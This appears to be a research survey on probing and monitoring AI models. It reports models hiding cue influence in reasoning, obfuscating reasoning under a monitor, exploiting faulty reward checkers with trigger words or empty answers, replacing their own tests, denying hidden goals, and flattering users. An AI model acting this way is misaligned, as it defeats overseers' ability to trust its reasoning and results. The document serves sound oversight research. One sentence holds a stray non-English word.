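Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to recognize whether a request to an AI assistant with tools requires outside information, a calculation, or an action that changes something in the world. For half of their training data, they wrote eight requests for each everyday scenario, one for each combination of these three properties, so that topic was a poor guide to the label. On ordinary test requests, the probes got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for classifiers that used only the text.

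The researchers then tested the probes and the text-only classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request already contains the answer. The probes got all three properties right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only classifiers. Misleading wording thus lowered accuracy by 30 to 34 points for the probes and 45 to 50 points for the classifiers, which suggests that the probes still depended on wording, but less than the classifiers did.

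These labels concern tools rather than harm, so the result is evidence about what activations can contain, not about any safety probe in use. It also reverses one of Wang and colleagues' findings. When prompted to classify the ordinary requests, the models got only 54% to 69% right, well below their own probes. The comparison favors the probes because they had 1,600 labeled examples, while the prompt contained four.

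Probes can be tested more strictly when the same text is honest in one conversation and dishonest in another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false. Many conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one. Because honest and dishonest answers are each combined with both replies, a probe can't get the label from the reply or the earlier answer alone. The研究 also controlled for length and the number of messages.

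They tested the probes on models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such models denied the same goal in the same way, but only one of them had it, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. With the reasoning removed, a monitor that reads text has no evidence for telling the lie from the true denial. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. In a related test on eight fine-tuned models, the probes had to separate a model's denials of its own goal from its denials of goals it did not have. The AUC was above 0.90 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the eighth.

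Wording can't explain the result on matching denials, but fine-tuning could if it left a trace in the activations whenever the hidden goal came up and the probe responded to that trace. This is less likely because the probe was trained on general falsehoods rather than on these goals, but it is still possible. The probe also did no better than a method that asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Over the eight models, that method had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

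Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran the probes on records of AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two test suites, while the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider when false alarms were held to 1%. At that threshold, the best probe on the largest Qwen model detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another leading open model. However, most of the training conversations are artificial, and the researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

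Given this and the results on instruction pairs, the training contrast is a better explanation than the activations for many of the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

### Mentioning a cue and using it

The reasoning a monitor reads may cite a factor that did not affect the model's answer, or omit one that did. Researchers study this by adding a cue to a prompt, such as a remark that a professor favors answer B, and checking whether the model's answer changes to B. If using the cue counts as the misbehavior, there are four cases, depending on whether the model used the cue and whether its reasoning mentions it.

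| | The answer follows the cue | The answer does not follow the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reasoning mentions the cue | The monitor should flag it | The monitor should pass it |
| The reasoning does not mention the cue | The monitor should flag it | The monitor should pass it |

A monitor that checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor flags everything in the top row and passes everything in the bottom row. It makes a wrong rejection when a model mentions the professor and then rejects the suggestion, and a wrong acceptance when a model silently adopts the suggestion. A monitor that understood whether the reasoning adopted or rejected the suggestion could avoid the wrong rejections, but this would not help it catch silent adoption.

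### False alarms on resisted cues

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted eight kinds of misleading cue in mathematics, science and ethics questions. Six open models answered the questions, and a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, monitored their reasoning. By the paper's measures, the monitor wrongly flagged 31% to 59% of all answers as following the cue, depending on the model, and missed cue-following in only 1% to 4% of all answers.

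These figures are not counts. Let F be the share of all answers that the monitor flagged, K the share in which the model kept its original answer, and C the share in which it switched to the cued one. The paper calculates

false alarms = F · K and missed cases = (1 − F) · C.

The formulas are right only if the monitor flags answers that follow the cue at the same rate as answers that don't, which a useful monitor would not do. Suppose 20 answers in 100 follow the cue and a perfect monitor flags exactly those 20. The formulas give 16% false alarms and 16% missed cases, but both true rates are zero.

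Even so, the monitor flagged too many answers. For Qwen3-14B, the false-alarm measure is 54.7%, so the monitor flagged at least that share of all answers. At most about 27% of answers followed the cue, so at least half of the flags fell on answers that had not followed it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the monitor gave too much weight to details such as whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, but their own numbers show that this could explain only some of its false alarms. Multiplying the rates in the same way shows that 7.2% of Qwen3-14B's answers mention the cue and resist it, compared with 54.7% for the false alarms. The monitor therefore flagged answers roughly seven times as often as the model mentioned the cue, so most of the false alarms must have had some other cause. The study shows that the monitor judged poorly, but not by simply looking for mentions of the cue.

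### Influence that the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve open models 498 questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the text mentions the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

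A monitor that read only final answers would have found no mention of the hint in 67% of these cases, compared with 12% for one that also read the reasoning. Models differed widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers mentioned the hint, though its reasoning did in 93% of cases.

Young detected mentions by keyword, which is a form-level check. For hints hidden in metadata, the keywords included "source", a word that long reasoning can easily contain for other reasons. A model can also defer to a professor without using the words "professor", "expert" or "authority". The first error overcounts mentions and the second undercounts them, so the true share of unacknowledged cases could be higher or lower than 11.8%. In some of those cases the hint may have had no influence, since a model can reach the hinted wrong answer through its own mistake.

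Many tests of reasoning monitors tell the monitored model to hide something. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, examined whether such tests show fairly how well monitors work. In their explicit version, the prompt told a model to act on a cue and conceal that it had done so. In the implicit version, the same cue appeared as a casual remark or, for exam questions, as a pattern in the positions of earlier correct answers. A GPT-5 monitor, which was told which cue to look for, then read the reasoning of seven models in the cases where the cue had changed their behavior.

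| Task | Implicit cues detected | Explicit cues detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | About 19% | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

Telling a model to hide the cue made detection easier in three of the four tasks, because the models often repeated the instruction in their reasoning, where the monitor could find it. Tests that include this instruction may overstate how well monitoring works when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. The coding task shows that implicit cues aren't always hard to detect. Detection also varied between models. On the multiple-choice questions, the monitor detected 75% of implicit cues for Grok 3 Mini but an average of 5% for the other six models.

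The researchers added system prompts like those developers might use to keep irrelevant details from biasing a model, and detection got worse. In the everyday choices, one prompt cut detection of implicit cues from 16% to 5%, while the cues changed almost as many choices as before. In many of the cases the monitor missed with these prompts, the model's reasoning discussed the cue and then dismissed it. Even a monitor that interpreted this reasoning correctly would wrongly report that the cue had no effect.

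Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, distinguish mentioning a cue from stating a decision to follow it. A model can mention that a user is conservative and then adjust its answer without ever stating that it will. They gave 15 open models questions along with cues about the user's preferences, either as a direct summary or as raw material such as emails. The cues appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

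All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and also when the preference came through a tool. Answers that followed the preference without stating the decision were also more common with tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. AI agents get much of their information through tools, so tests that put every cue in the user's message may again be too favorable. The effect sizes depend on which language model judged the reasoning. A second judge found more stated decisions for every model, but the main comparisons held.

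### Misread text and missing information

Detection can fail because the monitor misreads the reasoning or because the reasoning lacks the information. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make this distinction exact. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property that the monitor should detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the prompt already reveals. If δ is the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

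0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

When the reasoning reveals nothing new, the right-hand side is zero and no monitor can gain anything. Suppose half of all programs cheat and the prompt gives no clue which. Reasoning that showed for certain whether a program cheats would carry ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. Reasoning that carried only 0.02 units would allow a gain of at most √0.04 = 0.2, so the best monitor could be right at most 70% of the time.

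A real monitor may do worse than the best possible one. It may fail to predict from the reasoning what the model will do, or it may predict this correctly but misjudge it. Yang and colleagues give an example of misjudgment in which a model openly stated that it had used a misleading cue and the monitor called this reasonable. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgment to be the larger error for current models, because these models are not good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

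An experiment can separate the two kinds of failure by keeping the monitor fixed and changing how much information the text contains. Duzan and Stickland came close to this by rewriting some cues so that a model could use them only by connecting a long chain of facts, after checking that the models could not do this without written reasoning. The same monitor's detection rate in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. The monitor could evidently recognize an influence when it was explicit in the reasoning, so missing information probably caused many of the original failures. The 49% that it still missed could be either kind of failure. The strongest models had to write out their steps only when chains reached 15 links, compared with 6 for other models, so more capable models may leave more out of their written reasoning.

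Gema and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied which parts of it the monitor could access. A monitor based on GPT-5.6-Luna detected tailored answers with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when it was given the prompt, reasoning and answer. Access to the reasoning contributed 0.01 to 0.02 of that AUC when the preference was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the preference came through a tool. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the reasoning in every condition. Either the reasoning contained little information about tailoring that the answer didn't already show, or neither monitor could extract it. The monitors' failure doesn't prove that the information was absent, but absence is the simpler explanation here because the models often left their decision unstated.

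### Training a model under a reasoning monitor

These experiments test models as they are, but a model's reasoning can change if a developer uses a monitor's verdicts in training. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They studied coding agents that learned reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure. As Duzan and Stickland summarize the results, a monitor that read the reasoning did better than one that had access only to the actions, but training against the monitor led to obfuscated reasoning. Because the penalty depends on what the monitor detects, a model can avoid it by behaving well or by leaving out the sentences that reveal its bad behavior.

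Anwar and colleagues found the same outcome in 2026 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on hard mathematics problems, using an answer checker with a deliberate flaw that let some wrong answers pass. The reward combined the checker's verdict with the verdict of a monitor that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still giving answers that exploited the flaw, so to a developer who watched only the monitor, the cheating would have appeared to stop.

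They also found that reasoning can become less revealing when nobody rewards or penalizes it. A reward based only on the final answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning clear. Duzan and Stickland report a similar change in a preliminary test, where their monitor detected less at later stages of training in an OLMo model that had learned reward hacking.

Other studies have found no such harm. OpenAI's 2025 work found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest training runs of the time. This result and that of Anwar and colleagues can both be right, because OpenAI studied ordinary training of large models, while Anwar and colleagues used small models and tasks with a built-in way to cheat. Gema and colleagues tested whether telling the 15 models that a system would review their reasoning was enough to make them less open. The gap between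 tool results and user messages changed by at most 7 percentage points, narrowing for some models and widening for others. The test used an instruction rather than training, so it doesn't show what a penalty would do.

Developers have sometimes applied such a penalty by mistake, so keeping monitors out of the reward is harder than it may seem. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic about training that accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought.

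To counter obfuscation, Anwar and colleagues propose an extra reward for reasoning that predicts the model's output. They compare each output's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability over 16 pieces of reasoning about the same question, and the reward is high when the first is much greater. This requires no labels of good and bad behavior. In their experiments, the extra reward prevented obfuscation even when the monitor's verdict was part of the training reward, and it reduced reward hacking.

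The method comes without a guarantee, for a reason that their equations make plain. With O for the output, the quantity that it rewards has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Only I(Y; Z | X) helps a monitor detect the property Y. Training could raise the total by increasing only the other term, for example by producing reasoning that reveals which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats. In the experiments, monitoring was generally more accurate when the total was higher.

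## What models learn when trained against a check that reads form

Most of the tests so far used fixed texts. In training, the texts change because the policy writes more of whatever the check rewards. Experiments have shown that a dependence on form that affects few verdicts in an audit can come to decide nearly all of them during training, or can have no effect because the policy never exploits it.

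### A planted trigger

Egashira and colleagues built answer checkers with known faults so they could compare each verdict with the true one throughout training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then tested them on new questions.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
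| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in one common layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rejecting a common layout did almost no harm, because the models stopped using it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write English that the checker's language detector mistook for another language.

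The last two checkers apply the same rule to different words, but the results varied widely. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of its answer and then did the arithmetic mostly as before. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the output, since it couldn't run code. In the paper's example, it gives −33.054 for the sum above, when the right answer is 79.637.

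In GRPO and DAPO, training favors an answer with reward r according to its advantage,

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Once every answer contains the trigger, every reward is 1, so no answer has an advantage and the policy stops learning. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy's arithmetic was still largely intact at that point, so its accuracy stalled. The policy trained with "python" as the trigger had already replaced arithmetic with imitation code, and equal rewards could not reverse that change.

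The pattern held in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Reaching the trigger

Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage to measure whether it tends to appear in good or bad answers. The conditional advantage is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated from the true verdicts instead of the faulty checker's. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A trigger that appears in the right answer and one wrong answer then has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a trigger that appears only in two wrong answers has −0.58.

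The researchers then ran the experiment on OLMo with about 60 three-word trigger phrases, each in its own training run. Four of the runs illustrate the results.

| What the trigger phrase does | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats part of the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| Announces a check of the work | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
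| Describes adding to a running total | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| Introduces the first addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Phrases that appeared with correct work became more common as correct work did, and accuracy stalled whether the phrases were common or rare at the start. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but usually disappeared as the policy learned arithmetic if they were rare. The first two phrases in the table have similar conditional advantages, and one was only about twice as common as the other, yet one policy ended at 2% and the other at 89%.

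A model that never writes the trigger can't learn to exploit it. An instruction-trained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote the trigger, "python", during training, so it learned almost as if the checker had no fault. The same checker reduced the other Qwen model to 0.6%.

Checker flaws based on answer length were harder to exploit than those based on a word. When the checker passed wrong answers whose length was within a certain range, learning was usually just slower, and the wrong-acceptance rate stayed below 30%. Accuracy tended to stall when the range was wide or close to the length that answers reached under a correct checker.

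The trigger also had to work reliably. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. At 80%, the policy learned much more slowly but didn't collapse permanently. The Qwen run started to collapse but recovered after about step 100.

Egashira and colleagues give no cause for this. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. If imitation code is nearly always wrong, it earns an average reward of 0.5 when the trigger works half the time, so ordinary arithmetic earns more once the policy gets over half its sums right. The policy starts at about 20%, so it would have to improve at arithmetic before the imitation code took over. An unreliable trigger also leaves some wrong answers unrewarded,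 so training can still favor right ones.

The researchers also tried using a correct checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most stalls into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B judging each answer against a reference. The smaller model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its outputs were the same short phrase introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge passed about 90% of the outputs.

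Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.01. Ignoring any rescaling of the rewards, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by exp(100), so the penalty barely restrained the model.

The researchers then gave several judges ten responses on five sets of questions. The responses were either punctuation or openings like the one above, with no content, so every acceptance was an error.

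| Judge | Average wrong acceptances | Highest rate for one response on one set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A preference for phrases that sound like reasoning may not be the only cause. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the response. One result fits this: removing the question from the prompt cut the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics. On the two sets of general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one, but only from 62.3%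 to 50.1% on the other. The wording of the empty responses also mattered, as their success rates with the same judge varied widely.

The last row of the table shows the judge after the researchers' repair. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these sentences as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The repaired judge still agreed well with people on ordinary answers. But most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples, which had already reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

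Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed inputs and never trained a policy against it. Gupta and Joshi describe another study that tested a similar repair in training. Without the repair, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. The repair, which trained the judge on the responses that had misled it, prevented all eight collapses seen without it across two datasets. A new search still found responses that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the repair stopped these policies from collapsing but did not remove the judges' underlying weakness.

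### Accuracy on fixed data

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-written rules with language models as checkers for mathematics. On fixed data, more than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers. They also fine-tuned that model to make it more accurate.

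On the rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the model's precision (the share of answers it accepted that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each checker, the more accurate checker gave worse results.

| Checker used in training | Best average score on six benchmarks | Exploited by the policy |
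| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules and the original model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 55.6 | Yes |

After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned checker, the training reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had begun to write single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't include the full damage.

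The policy didn't exploit xVerify-3B, an even more accurate checker with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, so higher accuracy wasn't what made the other checker exploitable. xVerify-3B gives its verdict directly, while the exploited checker writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer this reasoning, and that training on direct verdicts makes a checker less sensitive to irrelevant features. They didn't train two otherwise identical checkers with and without written reasoning, so the difference could also come from xVerify-3B's size or training data.

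Tests with deliberately misleading answers would not have predicted the result well either. The policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker, which accepted 29.5% of empty symbols, but not the original model, which accepted 23.6%. The researchers suggest that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the original model. That is possible, but the same policy did exploit a checker that was only slightly easier to mislead.

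### Process reward models

For process reward models, the difference between results on fixed texts and results in training was even larger. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased worked solutions, lengthened or shortened them, and reordered sentences within steps, all without changing the meaning. Two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen, were close to ideal on this test, as their average scores moved by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

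The models did less well on tests that changed the meaning. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, the average score fell by 0.78 for the Qwen model but only 0.15 for the Skywork model. When they changed the numbers in the question but not in the solution, the score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork.

The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork model scoring, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen model scoring, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

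Low accuracy alone proves little, since such a small policy might have failed at AIME problems even with a perfect checker. The important finding is that the reward rose so far without a matching gain in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which training on a process reward model's scores lowered a policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems and scored them again to see how much of the Skywork gain depended on wording.

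| Solutions | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Rephrasing had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in the fixed-text test, although that test used the larger Skywork model. The policy had apparently found wording that raised its score, unlike the wording of ordinary solutions.

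The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing. The paper calls it the "content component", but it can't be correct content, because hardly any of the answers were right. Elaborate but mistaken reasoning would fit both results. If so, more than half of the gain came from the solutions' content, which the reward model misjudged, and making the reward model ignore wording would not remove that part.

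The Qwen result has a different explanation. That model scores a solution by its worst step, so the policy learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem, and then stop. The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a high score is arguably correct if the score measures only whether any step is wrong. The mistake was to use that score to judge whether the policy had solved the problem.

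### Errors that did little harm

Some checkers make many systematic errors without ruining the policy. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models to write short Python programs on a public set of tasks, with the reward based on about three tests per task. These tests often pass programs that are wrong in cases the tests don't cover. A second group of runs differed only in using about 105 tests per task for the reward.

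Over five pairs of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, policies trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more training reward than those trained on the stronger tests. On new tasks, all scored with the larger test set, the policies trained on the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups had improved, so the small gap doesn't mean that training failed.

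The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests barely rose during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in 800-step runs with two other model families. Zhang audited all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed because the larger tests have faults and sometimes reject correct programs.

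The models were already writing these wrong programs before training. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, accepted wrong programs gave the same wrong outputs at least as often before training as after it. Training also did little to favor wrong programs, because an accepted wrong program receives the same reward as a right one. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger tests, so training did reinforce mistakes there. But a mistake that passes the tests for one task seldom helps with another, whereas a trigger word or an empty opening works on almost every question.

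These tests run the program, so their errors arise because they check behavior incompletely, not because they depend on form. The experiment covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model might find wrong programs that these models never wrote.

Errors that a policy can't exploit may still reduce its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct entries in an answer key with wrong answers the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the entries wrong and 9.8 points lower with all of them wrong.

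### Gains from random rewards

A policy's score can also rise when the reward is unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so J is 0 and the theory predicts no systematic learning.

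The gain didn't generalize well. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of problems. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the survey sets out three explanations.

Clipping limits how far a single training update can change the probability of an answer. This limit can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a code-like style, which seems to help it with mathematics. Imitation code had the opposite effect in the "python" experiment, so the same style can accompany right answers in one model and wrong ones in another.

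Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. They report gains in other model families too, and attribute the gains to the strength of the model. The disagreement is unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

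Rewarding format alone can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its mathematics if the model often solves problems but presents its answers in a way the benchmark's checker can't read. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing every result with runs that use random rewards and runs that reward only format. Unless training with a check beats both, the results don't show that the check is useful as a source of reward.

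### A policy that replaces its test

A policy can also earn false rewards by replacing the check instead of writing answers that wrongly pass it. In one experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medium and hard programming problems, in a setup with a deliberate flaw that let an answer replace the test meant to grade it. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to use the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79% of its answers passed only the model's own version of the test, and another 14% were correct but replaced the test anyway. Models trained without the flaw hardly ever tried to replace the test.

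This failure happened because the original test no longer decided the reward, not because the test checked form. Even a perfectly accurate test would not have prevented it. Developers need to prevent the policy from changing the test, which is a matter of computer security.

The experiment also shows that a rare behavior can spread when honest success is rare. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. If exactly one earns a reward, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 1.0 for each rewarded answer when half succeed. On a problem the model can't solve, training therefore very strongly reinforces a single answer that replaces the test. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a similar weakness in which only two of eight models learned to exploit it. When the researchers first trained six models on examples that occasionally included the behavior, two went on to use it heavily and the other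 four used it little or not at all.

### Why audits and training results disagree

An audit measures how often a check errs on a given set of texts, while training pushes a model toward the texts that the check rewards most. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the check always rewards. An audit of 1,000 answers would find about one such error, a rate of 0.1%. A training run like those of Egashira and colleagues, with 256 answers at each of 500 steps, would produce about 128 answers with the phrase even if it never became more common. Whenever one of these answers gets a higher reward than the others in its group, training makes the phrase more likely.

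Audits also tend to start from ordinary answers. Rephrasing a full solution doesn't show how a process reward model will score a response that contains no solution, and a policy can learn to stop writing solutions during training. Similarly, policies trained under reasoning monitors stopped writing the kind of reasoning on which researchers had tested the monitors.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that audits on fixed texts may understate how often policies produce exploitable errors, but say nobody has yet measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Their main evidence comes from a checker that, without reference answers, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one. Neither model was training against the checker.

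An audit can also overstate the danger, because it doesn't show whether a policy will find the error. In one study in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Some of those six could have looked harmless if the run had ended at step 300.

An audit before training can predict wrong acceptances well when training doesn't change the policy's mistakes much. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated how often the weak tests passed programs that failed the larger set. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 with wrong acceptances during training. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

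The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. The choice of model matters, because Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to tamper with its tests even after training on examples that included tampering, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The survey found no training studies on checks of long tasks performed by AI agents.

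## Records from systems in use, and which failures form explains

Reports from systems in use cover some of what the training experiments leave out, including long tasks performed by AI agents and products with many users. They are harder to interpret because an investigator usually has one bad outcome and has to infer the cause, while an experimenter can change one feature of a text and see whether the verdict changes. The right remedy depends on the cause, since training a check to ignore layout doesn't help if nobody ran the check.

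### Four questions about a failure

Each question in this table identifies one kind of failure if the answer is yes.

| What went wrong | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Someone or something altered or bypassed the check, or nobody ran it | Did something other than the intended check decide the outcome? |
| The check lacked the necessary information | Would a careful expert who had only the check's input be unable to tell? |
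| The check had the wrong target | Could the verdict be right by the check's own criterion and the outcome still be bad? |
| The check read form in place of meaning | Would the verdict change if only the form of the text changed? |

It helps to ask these questions in this order, because a text's layout can't have affected a check that never received the text. Suppose the false answer from the earlier example, "Water boils at 80 °C at sea level", reaches users. The check may have crashed or received only the first three words. It may have worked correctly but tested only grammar. If it passes the sentence as a bullet point but fails it as plain prose, its result depends on form.

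If the answer to all four questions is no, the check probably lacks knowledge or skill. For example, it may lack a basic fact, such as the temperature at which water boils. A failure can also have several causes, particularly when an organization uses several checks that fail for different reasons.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

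According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automatic evaluations of the new model before launch generally looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

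On this account, the main problem was that the new reward had the wrong target. A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, and a reward could measure that perfectly while still favoring a reply that encourages a rash decision. The A/B test had much the same target, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem. An evaluation for sycophancy might have revealed it, but OpenAI's launch process did not yet include one.

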